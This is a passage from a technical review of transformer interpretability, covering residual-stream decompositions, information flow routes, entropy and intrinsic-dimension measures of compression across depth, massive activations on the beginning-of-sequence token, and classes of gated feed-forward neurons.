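The formula holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show what training produces. Its terms can also be positive or negative. *Through the Looking Glass* applied a similar decomposition to 18 models, splitting each head into its separate channels, and kept the signs. The terms that lowered the predicted token's score added up to a median of seven times the net total, so for each point of net support, components contributed about eight points in favour of the token and seven against it.

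Keeping the signs also changes how many components seem to matter. A single prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components if contributions are counted by absolute size, but on dozens if they are measured relative to the net total. Negative terms are not necessarily erasure, however, because a neuron can lower a token's score without cancelling anything an earlier component wrote.

### The network as a sum over paths

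Because each term in this sum still depends on earlier components, the *Primer* also expands the computation into paths, using a simplified model with two layers, each containing one head and no feed-forward sublayer. If one ignores normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, each head just multiplies what it reads by a matrix. Call the matrices $A$ and $B$. The first head turns the embedding $x$ into $x + Ax$, and the second adds $B$ times that result:

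$$W_U\big(x + Ax + B(x + Ax)\big) = W_U x + W_U A x + W_U B x + W_U B A x$$

The four terms correspond to four routes from the embedding to the output: one direct, one through the first head, one through the second head, and one through both in turn.

Suppose $x$ is (4, 0). The first head writes half of the first coordinate into the second. The second head reads only the second coordinate and writes −0.9 times its value back.

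| Path | Contribution to the final stream |
|---|---|
| Direct | (4, 0) |
| First head only | (0, 2) |
| Second head only | (0, 0) |
| First head, then second head | (0, −1.8) |
| Sum | (4, 0.2) |

The second coordinate goes from 0 to 2 and then to 0.2, so the second head has erased 90% of what the first head wrote, and it did this by adding an ordinary term to the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved" and that the updates accumulate monotonically. Neither statement is true of this example, which has the same additive structure.

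The path expansion helps identify erasure because it separates the sources of what a head writes. The sum over components gives only the second head's total output, $Bx + BAx$, while the path expansion isolates $BAx$, the part that responds to the first head. The patching test on the small model GELU-4L removed this kind of path by excluding one head's output from the values that later heads read.

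The number of paths doubles with every layer in this simplified model, so 12 layers give 4,096. In a real transformer, we can keep the expansion linear for attention by fixing the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for a given input. Feed-forward sublayers are harder to include because they are nonlinear and their output doesn't split cleanly among the components that contributed to their input.

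### What a citation to the survey can support

The *Primer* gives reasons to doubt a purely additive reading. Its section on the residual stream lists the growth of the stream's norm, neurons whose input and output weights point in opposite directions, and heads that remove earlier writes. It presents memory management as a hypothesis, with the GELU-4L experiment as evidence. Elsewhere it reviews copy suppression by attention heads and the finding that feed-forward updates promote concepts.

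The *Primer* can therefore support the statement that every component adds a term to the output scores, or that researchers had reported both promotion and erasure by 2024. It is weak support for a claim about what trained layers mostly do. The evidence for the promotion of concepts comes from the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, and that for the removal of an earlier write from the GELU-4L study by Janiak and colleagues. A reader who sees only the survey cited for either claim can't tell how narrow these experiments were.

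### How information flow routes work

Ferrando and Voita use the same additive structure to decide which computations matter for a particular prediction. They represent the forward pass as a graph whose nodes are the residual stream's states at each position after each attention and feed-forward sublayer. The edges are the vectors that add up to each state. A state after a feed-forward sublayer has two incoming edges, the unchanged stream and the sublayer's update. A state after attention has one incoming edge for the unchanged stream and one for each combination of a head and a source position.

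If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its share of a score called proximity:

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

The symbol $\lVert y \rVert_1$ stands for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies the method to models of written music, describes the score more simply as how much removing the term decreases the state's L1 norm, with increases counted as zero.

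The score comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022). Earlier work had measured a vector's contribution by its Euclidean length, which doesn't measure whether the vector points towards the sum. Euclidean length also squares every entry, so a few dimensions with extreme values can dominate it. The L1 norm reduces their influence.

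The algorithm finds the routes for a prediction by starting at the final state of the position that makes the prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, follows them back to earlier states, and repeats until it reaches the embeddings. The threshold was 0.01 for Llama 2 and 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 Small. The importance of an attention connection between two positions is the total over all heads.

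The method needs only one forward pass and no altered inputs. On a batch of 50 prompts from the task about Mary and John, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The routes it found consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching, but also included several heads that were active on almost every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita compared these prompts with others that used three different names, these generic heads did not appear in the difference between the two sets.

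### Why the score cannot show erasure

The maximum in the formula sets every negative score to zero. For a feed-forward update, removing the update from the new state leaves the stream as it was before, so the proximity becomes:

$$\mathrm{proximity} = \max\big(\lVert \text{stream after} \rVert_1 - \lVert \text{stream before} \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

So an update gets a positive score only if it increases the stream's L1 norm. The table shows the scores for several updates to a stream of (4, 0).

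| Update | New stream | Proximity of old stream | Proximity of update | Importance of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| (−1, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| (−3.6, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| (−1, 4) | (3, 4) | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The update (−1, 0) removes a quarter of the stream but has the same importance as an update that writes nothing. If the update removes 90% of the stream, both terms score zero and the formula gives no answer. In the last two rows, both updates write 4 in the second coordinate, but the one that also erases part of the first coordinate gets the higher score. So a component can be erasing part of the stream whether its score is zero or high.

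The score also depends strongly on an update's size relative to the stream. Suppose the two are perpendicular and both are spread evenly enough over their dimensions that L1 norms behave like ordinary lengths. An update 0.3 times as long as the stream then has an importance of about 6%, and one 0.1 times as long has about 0.5%, which is below the threshold used for Llama 2. A component can therefore drop out of the routes just because the stream has grown.

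### Findings on Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita recorded the importance of every head and feed-forward sublayer in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. Both kinds of component were more important in the lower layers, except that the last feed-forward sublayer was also highly important. The upper layers' importance scores could be lower because these layers contribute less new content, because their updates are smaller relative to the stream, or because more of their updates oppose it.

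Some of the most important heads had simple functions. The researchers classed a head as a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence came from the token just before. Almost all such heads were by far the most important in their layers. Other important heads, in the lower part of the network, carried information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. These heads may help assemble the words whose token information later fades at the final piece, but the scores can't show whether they contribute to that fading.

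In one cluster of positions with similar importance scores, 823 of the 826 were the first full stop in a text. At these positions, nearly every component outside the first and last few layers had an importance close to zero, so by this measure the stream passed through most of the network almost unchanged. Until the last three layers, the full stop functioned for later tokens much like the special token that marks the start of a text. An extremely large value in the stream at that position (a massive activation) would produce such low scores, because ordinary updates would be tiny beside it.

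Components also specialised by subject. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition problems were among the least important on general web text. Heads that were important for program code wrote vectors favouring related tokens. One in layer 17, for example, had an output direction whose top tokens included "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". For addition and subtraction, the importance of the feed-forward sublayers fell to zero in some layers. These sublayers may still contribute to arithmetic, because an update that shortens the stream would also score zero.

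### Methods that keep the sign

Researchers who use information flow routes can still look for suppression with a separate vocabulary projection. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) presents an interactive viewer built around the method. The viewer also projects each update onto the vocabulary and lists the tokens the update promotes and suppresses. In one example from the smallest OPT model, neurons in layer 5 suppress the input token. The evidence for that suppression comes from the projection. The importance score only determines which components the viewer highlights, so someone who inspects only those components could miss one that mainly erases information.

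Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, note that information flow routes have another limit, since their scores do not depend on which token the model is predicting. A component can rank as important because it lengthens the stream, even if it lowers the predicted token's score. Their alternative starts with each component's direct logit attribution and passes it back through the network, keeping its sign. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also traces contributions to a chosen target. It outperformed information flow routes and other methods at identifying the input tokens that mattered to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three datasets.

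In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that their scores for the strength of connections between components predicted the damage from cutting those connections, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But these scores measure only size, so the test does not check the signs. They also demonstrate a limitation of the signed credit on the task with two names. Components in the first layer received high credit even on control prompts without the task, where they behaved like a constant bias.

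## Measuring compression across depth (2019–2026)

Measuring compression requires a set of vectors to compare, such as those for all the tokens of one text or for one token from each of many texts, whereas attribution methods trace one prediction at a time. Since 2019, researchers have used mutual information, intrinsic dimension and matrix-based entropy, and the depth at which they find compression depends on the measure. The best-known pattern, a sharp drop in entropy in the middle layers of language models, comes largely from a single vector at the start of the text that has an extremely large norm.

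### Information about the input token

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how much information a token's vector retains about the identity of the input token. They trained six-layer transformers on the same English sentences for three tasks: predicting the next token, restoring masked or replaced tokens (as BERT does), and translation. In the translation model, they studied only the encoder, which processes the source sentence.

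Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Here $T$ is the input token and $C$ is the cluster its vector falls into at a given layer. The researchers used clusters because the formula needs categories and vectors are continuous. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. The mutual information is zero if every cluster contains the same mix of tokens, and highest if each cluster contains only one kind of token.

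In the next-token model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. Information about the input token fell much less in the translation encoder, probably because the decoder needs the exact word to produce the translation. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at the current position.

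This recovery is possible only because the measure covers one position at a time. Attention can bring information back to a position from other positions, but a layer as a whole cannot gain information about the input, because the model computes that layer entirely from the previous one. A fall at one position does not show that the model has lost the information, since other positions may still contain it.

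Clustering also makes the estimate harder to interpret. It groups vectors by distance, so the clusters mostly reflect the vectors' largest components. If later layers add context that is ten times as large as the part identifying the token, the clusters will reflect the context and the estimate will fall, even though a linear probe could still recover the token's identity. The 2019 result is consistent with the early fading of token information in Llama, but it can't show whether later layers remove that information or add larger components alongside it. Voita and colleagues also warn that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples in high-dimensional spaces.

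### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the wire itself curves through three dimensions. A common way to estimate it, called TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i1}$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_{i2}$:

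$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

In spaces with many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is high. The estimate would be 1.4 if the second neighbour were always twice as far away as the first, and 10.5 if it were always only 10% farther.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied this method to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. They averaged the token vectors in each sequence to get one point. They took the vectors after layer normalisation, so a single very long vector could hardly dominate the average.

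In the protein models, the estimate rose within the first third of the layers to a peak of about 20 to 32, depending on model size. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again towards its value at the input. In the two larger image models, it peaked at 28 and 32, dropped to 22 at about 40% of the depth, and reached a second, lower peak in deeper layers. The first peak appeared early in training, while most of the contraction in the layers after it developed later in training.

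The contraction made some information easier to find. Just after the first peak, distantly related proteins were most likely to be each other's neighbours, as were images of the same kind of object. The vectors varied along fewer dimensions, but the remaining variation matched meaningful categories better. The late rise also means that compression in these models does not increase steadily towards the output.

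In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) cite many studies that found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls later, including a 2025 study of text by Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues represented each text by its last token, which in a language model can draw on everything before it. Their title refers to a "high-dimensional abstraction phase", so they associate abstraction with the expanded layers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues associate it with the layers after the contraction.

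Schulte and Rügamer found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, but they argue that it doesn't show the true intrinsic dimension. They prove that a function can't increase a set's dimension if it stretches distances only by a limited factor, as neural network layers do. Such a function can't turn a line into a sheet, for example. The true dimension could therefore only stay the same or fall with depth, whereas the estimates rise in the early layers.

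That proof is less decisive for a single token position, because it covers the vectors of the whole sequence together. The last token's vector receives information from other positions, so attention could give it coordinates it lacked before. Their second argument avoids this problem. A model has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length can produce only a finite number of vectors, and a finite set of points has dimension 0 in every layer. The estimates must therefore reflect some other property of how the vectors are spread out.

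In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings the ratios between them closer to 1 and raises the estimate of intrinsic dimension. The vectors also get longer with depth, but length alone can't explain the change, because doubling the length of every vector leaves the ratios unchanged. The estimates closely follow matrix-based entropy, which suggests that they rise when the vectors spread over more directions and fall when the vectors spread over fewer.

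### The entropy valley

Matrix-based entropy starts from a matrix $X$ whose rows are the vectors to compare. If $\sigma_j$ are its singular values, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Each $p_j$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along one direction. The entropy is 0 when all the vectors lie on one line through the origin, and $\log n$ when $n$ vectors of equal length are perpendicular to each other. Effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them, so the largest one affects it less.

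*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to apply the formula. Prompt entropy uses all the token vectors of one text and measures how much they differ. Dataset entropy uses one average vector per text and measures how much these averages differ. Prompt entropy can therefore be low even when different texts have clearly different average vectors.

On Wikipedia text, the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M dropped steeply in the middle layers and then recovered, a pattern called a compression valley. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to a billion parameters, and deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Among five image transformers, the one that predicts the next patch of an image showed a valley. The researchers concluded that next-token training leads a model to filter out detail halfway through and expand the representation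 again later.

Results on other tasks are evidence against a general loss of information in the valley. Skean and colleagues used the vectors from each layer for 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic and grouping similar ones. An intermediate layer beat the last layer on nearly all of them, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The distinctions between texts that these tasks depend on were easier to use in the middle layers than in the last layer, though the middle layers could still have lost details that the tasks don't need.

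Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points within each layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers showed only mild compression, but entropy was much lower after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. They concluded that residual connections drive the entropy valley and filter out information.

A simpler explanation for the difference is that the stream may already have contained a dominant direction before the addition. Suppose the stream holds ten perpendicular vectors, one of length 100 and the rest of length 1. A sublayer then adds ten updates of length 1, each in its own new direction. The updates alone have an entropy of 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the stream after the addition has an entropy of about 0.02. The addition filtered nothing out, and it raised the stream's entropy slightly, from 0.01.

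### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to such a vector. Many language models place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before the text. In the early layers, a few entries of the BOS vector become enormous (the massive activations mentioned earlier). The vector's length typically jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, and prompt entropy collapses at the same point.

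The researchers proved that this has to happen. Let $x_0$ be the BOS vector, $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other token vectors. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_0$ and token $i$, then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest total squared length that the vectors have along any one direction, so it is at least their total along the direction of $x_0$. BOS contributes all of its squared length $M$ to that total, and each other token contributes the part of its squared length that lies along $x_0$.

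All the squared singular values add up to $M + R$, so the largest direction's share is at least

$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

This share approaches 1 when BOS is much longer than all the other vectors combined, even if none of them point in its direction ($\alpha = 0$). The entropy can then be at most

$$H(X) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. The last term covers the case in which the rest of the squared length is spread evenly over the other directions. As $p$ approaches 1, the whole bound goes to zero. In Pythia-410M, the measured entropy nearly matched the bound in the middle layers, and the alignment term $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. So the length of BOS, rather than its similarity to the other tokens, accounts for the low value.

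The first row of the table below describes ten perpendicular token vectors of length 1, the first of which stands for BOS. The other rows show how different changes affect the entropy.

| State of the vectors | Entropy of all ten | Entropy without the first |
|---|---|---|
| All have length 1 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| The first grows to length 100 | 0.009 | 2.20 |
| The first has length 100, and the other nine merge into three groups of identical vectors | 0.008 | 1.10 |
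| The first has length 100, and the other nine grow to length 50 | 2.14 | 2.20 |

In the second row, the entropy falls from 2.30 to about 0.009, although the other nine vectors have not changed. A layer can produce this drop by adding a large vector to the first token, without removing anything from ordinary tokens. In the last row, the entropy recovers because the ordinary vectors are longer, although their directions are the same. The entropy can therefore fall and recover without any change in how ordinary tokens differ in direction.

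In the third row, by contrast, the nine ordinary tokens have lost most of their differences, but the entropy of all ten hardly changes because BOS already dominates it. When the BOS vector is very long, prompt entropy barely reflects whether the other tokens are compressed.

### The correlation and the ablations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the two changes occur together in six trained models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Using 7,500 school mathematics problems, they correlated the change in the length of the BOS vector at each layer with the change in entropy at the same layer. The correlation averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its BOS vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate. They saw the same pattern in three larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters,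 on a single problem.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorem already guarantees that a long enough BOS vector lowers the entropy. It does confirm that the vector becomes long enough in real models, and does so at the depth where the valley begins.

The researchers then removed the massive activation to test whether it caused the compression. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted only the first layer's feed-forward update at the BOS position. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the BOS vector stayed at most twice as long as the other vectors, when it is normally at least a hundred times as long. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, the massive activation builds up over several layers, so they had to delete the updates in more than one layer. This also removed the compression.

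In Llama, the ablation also removed the attention sinks, defined as heads that give BOS an average attention weight of at least 0.3. Normally 85% to 100% of the heads were sinks, but none were after the ablation. In Pythia-410M, however, the sinks remained after the compression disappeared. Massive activations therefore explain the low entropy in all three models, but they can't be the only cause of attention sinks.

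Gemma 7B reaches the same result differently. Its token vectors all start out very long, then the ordinary ones shrink while BOS stays long. A sublayer can shorten a vector only by adding an update that points partly against it, so this model removes something from ordinary tokens. But if they all shrink by a similar factor without changing direction, normalisation cancels the change before it reaches later sublayers.

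### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used these results to propose that language models process text in three phases. Like an earlier account of "stages of inference", their proposal says that layers at different depths do different kinds of work.

In the first phase, roughly the first 20% of the layers, heads spread their attention over many tokens, which mixes information between positions. In some models this phase lasts only one layer. The researchers measured this mixing with the entropy of each token's attention weights, which is high when a head attends to many tokens about equally. This score was around 0.7 to 0.75 in the first layers and then fell abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4.

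The second phase, from about 20% to 85% of the depth, starts when the massive activation appears. Many heads then attend mostly to BOS. The value vectors they read there are close to zero, so these heads write almost nothing and the mixing largely stops. The number of these heads depends on the text, but the amount of mixing in the early layers hardly does.

In the last phase, the ordinary token vectors grow until the BOS vector is less than ten times as long as they are, and the entropy recovers. In most of the models, heads switch to narrow attention patterns, such as attending to the previous or current token. The researchers think this lets the model refine its prediction for each token.

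Performance on different tasks partly fits these phases. Linear classifiers trained on the vectors from each layer were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the depth. Next-token predictions, read from each layer with the logit lens, improved towards the end, and perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, also read with the logit lens, stayed flat until about halfway and then rose sharply.

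The account is weakest in explaining why the middle layers do well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context while redundant detail is lost. But the dominant direction in their theorem comes from the BOS token. The first token can attend only to itself, so if it is always the same token, its vector is the same for every text and contains no information about the text. The information that makes the middle layers useful for classification must therefore be in the other tokens' vectors, and the massive activation does not show that those vectors have become simpler.

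The attention sinks do support a more limited claim. If a head that used to copy information from several tokens now attends mainly to BOS and writes almost nothing, it adds less information from other positions to the stream, but this doesn't show that the head removes information already there.

### What remains without the first token

The direct test would be to compute the entropy of the intact model's tokens without BOS, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this. The Llama ablation comes closest because it gives BOS about the same norm as the other tokens, but it also changes how later heads behave.

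How much compression is left after the ablation depends on the unit of the reported entropy. The paper's text gives 0.4 to 0.5 bits. At 0.5 bits, a single direction would still hold at least 89% of the total squared length, which would be strong compression even without the massive activation. But charts elsewhere in the paper label the same measure as normalised entropy, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. For a 100-token input, half of the maximum corresponds to about ten equally strong directions, which is much less compressed.

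Cosine similarity provides further evidence because it ignores vector length. Schulte and Rügamer cite a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that the vectors of tokens from the same text become more similar through the layers of Llama. In a long text, few pairs include the first token, so BOS alone could not produce this increase. Ordinary tokens within a text therefore seem to grow more alike, at least in direction. But adding the same vector to all of them would have the same effect without changing the distances between them.

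Another way to exclude BOS is to compare the last tokens of different texts. Schulte and Rügamer did this and found that the average cosine similarity barely changed with depth, staying near 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and near 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Matrix-based entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the last token collects details of its own text, which moves the vectors of different texts apart.

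Pythia-6.9B was also one of the six models with a BOS-driven valley. Its entropy within a text collapses when the BOS vector grows, but its entropy across the last tokens of different texts rises early on. The two entropies are computed from different sets of vectors, so a valley in prompt entropy is compatible with growing differences between texts.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a contraction in the middle layers that does not involve BOS. They had Qwen3-8B solve school mathematics problems and recorded the vector at the last position each time the model generated a token. The estimated intrinsic dimension of these vectors was lowest in the middle layers. They saw the same general pattern in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

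They interpret the contraction as a shift from specific words to abstract rules. To test this, they gave the model short sequences with the same pattern but different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". In the middle layers, the vectors for the two vocabularies were arranged more similarly. Classifiers trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary also worked better on the other there, while classifiers for the word itself worked less well.

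However, the classifiers were trained on each layer's update, not on the residual stream, so the results suggest only that the middle layers write more about the pattern and less about the word. The stream may still contain the word if an earlier layer wrote it and no later layer removed it. The estimate of intrinsic dimension also has the weaknesses that Schulte and Rügamer describe, and the vectors are not independent samples because successive steps of one answer share most of their text.

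### Where the measures place compression

The table lists the sets of vectors separately because the pattern depends on them at least as much as on the formula.

| Measure | Vectors compared | Models | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the input token | Occurrences of frequent tokens | Six-layer next-token model | Falls |
| Mutual information with the input token | Occurrences of frequent tokens | Six-layer masked model | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
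| Intrinsic dimension | Average vector of each sequence | Protein and image models | Early peak, contraction, later rise |
| Intrinsic dimension | Last position at each step of an answer | Qwen3-8B | Lowest in the middle layers |
| Intrinsic dimension and entropy | Last token of each text | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B | Rise early, fall later |
| Entropy | All tokens of one text, including the first | Pythia, Llama 3 and others | Drops in the early or middle layers, recovers late |

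Only two rows could support the claim that late layers of language models compress. One records a loss of information about the input token in the 2019 model, while information about the next token increased. The other records a fall in entropy and estimated dimension, measured across the last tokens of different texts. Schulte and Rügamer left the final layer out of most of these measurements because the final normalisation changes its vectors drastically, so the fall occurs in the layers before it.

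Prompt entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again in the late layers, so it doesn't support the claim. If low entropy counts as compression, the late layers expand the representation. The recovery also means that the dip can't show a permanent loss of information, but it doesn't rule one out, because new information could restore the entropy without restoring the old details.

### Phases of prediction in newer models

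*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks where the stream stores information about the next token. The researchers trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They extracted the directions of the stream that each lens changes most and compared them between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, and the researchers used this pattern to divide each model into three phases.

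On average, the phases covered 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers, so their boundaries were close to those in the mix, compress, refine account. But the effective rank of the stream's vectors, measured on text from several sources, rose through the first phase and then stayed roughly stable in the second instead of dropping. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a modest dip, of about 80 dimensions. The two accounts differ partly because they are based on different sets of vectors and different formulas, so similar boundaries do not mean the same process takes place between them.

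The list of likely next tokens narrowed in the second phase. The share of positions where the lens ranked the final prediction first rose to about 56%, and the gap between that share and the share where it ranked in the top five shrank steadily. The plain logit lens found the final prediction at no more than about 10% of positions in this phase, so the information was mostly in directions that the output matrix doesn't read.

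In the last phase, the updates became up to ten times as long, and in seven of the eight models their effective rank fell, meaning that the layers wrote along fewer directions. The logit lens's share rose to between 30% and 50%. The fall in rank doesn't by itself show that the stream loses information, because a low-rank update can leave all the other directions unchanged.

A more certain prediction can also look like compression. With depth, the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which lowers the entropy of the predicted distribution. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this entropy falls faster near the end of the model, in the same layers where the entropy of the token vectors rises again. The two entropies can move in opposite directions because one measures probabilities over the vocabulary and the other measures how vectors spread out in the residual stream.

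In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the additional layers, while the first and last phases grow slowly. The researchers conclude that extra depth mostly helps a model choose between candidates it has already found. They did not intervene on the models, so their evidence shows what correlates with depth, but not which updates narrow the set of candidates.

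## Which layers reinforce and which remove (2024–2026)

Entropy and intrinsic dimension describe a set of vectors after a layer has acted on them, so they don't show whether the layer's update strengthened a direction already in the stream or opposed it. Two studies from 2025 examined this and seem to disagree. One compared the weights of individual neurons and found that neurons in the early-middle layers mostly strengthen what they detect, while those in the last layers lean towards removing it. The other compared each layer's actual update with the stream and found nearly the reverse, with layers erasing through most of the first half of the model and reinforcing in the second. Both discuss an earlier proposal that the final layers of language models remove features that are no longer needed.

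### Four stages, ending in residual sharpening

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, based that proposal on two interventions. They deleted a layer by passing the stream on unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers by running the later one first. The GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72% to 95% of their top-1 prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, made every model's predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2.

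Swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This fits the view that each layer adds a term to the residual stream and that the order of neighbouring terms hardly matters. It doesn't show whether those terms reinforce what is already in the stream or remove it.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, on models from five families with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages. In the first, detokenization, attention heads focus on nearby tokens and assemble words from their pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) later traced this step to layer 1 of Llama2-7B. There, attention carries a signal from a word's earlier pieces, and the feed-forward sublayer combines it with the embedding of the last piece.

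The second stage, feature engineering, builds up meaning. Linear classifiers that judged whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences did best on vectors from the middle layers, although the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions there. Prediction ensembling starts at about the midpoint, where many neurons jointly turn these features into candidates for the next token. In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model supposedly removes obsolete features that add noise to the prediction.

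Some evidence for sharpening comes from neurons' value vectors. Lad and colleagues projected each vector onto the vocabulary and looked for those that give a few tokens extreme scores. They called a neuron a prediction neuron if these scores were positive and a suppression neuron if they were negative. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers, where the feed-forward updates also have larger norms.

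They also tested sharpening by running each of five consecutive layers twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its final prediction more certain. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

A prediction can become more certain without removal, however. Raising the leading token's score by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering every other token's score by 1. Repeating layers that reinforce the leading candidates would therefore sharpen the prediction too.

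The count of suppression neurons has a different weakness, because a value vector shows which tokens a neuron can push down but not whether those tokens' directions were in the stream when it fired. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, two of the five families, the neurons are also gated, so their coefficients can be negative, which turns suppression into promotion. Finding out whether a neuron removes something requires comparing what it writes with what it reads.

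### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, made this comparison for every feed-forward neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The comparison uses only the models' weights and takes less than a minute per model.

A gated neuron writes its value vector $v$ multiplied by a coefficient $m$, which depends on its gate $g$ and its key $k$. This changes the amount of $k$ in the stream by

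$$m\,(v \cdot k) = \sigma(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot k)\,(v \cdot k)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised stream. In most of these models, $\sigma$ is Swish, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones.

When the gate is open, $\sigma(x \cdot g)$ is positive. If $v$ and $k$ then point in similar directions, the change has the same sign as $x \cdot k$, so the neuron strengthens what it read along its key. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens what it read.

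Reversing both $k$ and $v$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between $g$ and $v$, so only the sign of the cosine between $k$ and $v$ is meaningful. Gerstner and Schütze used these two cosines to define six classes, and treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons.

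| Class | Cosine of key and value | Cosine of gate and value, ignoring sign | Share of OLMo-7B's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
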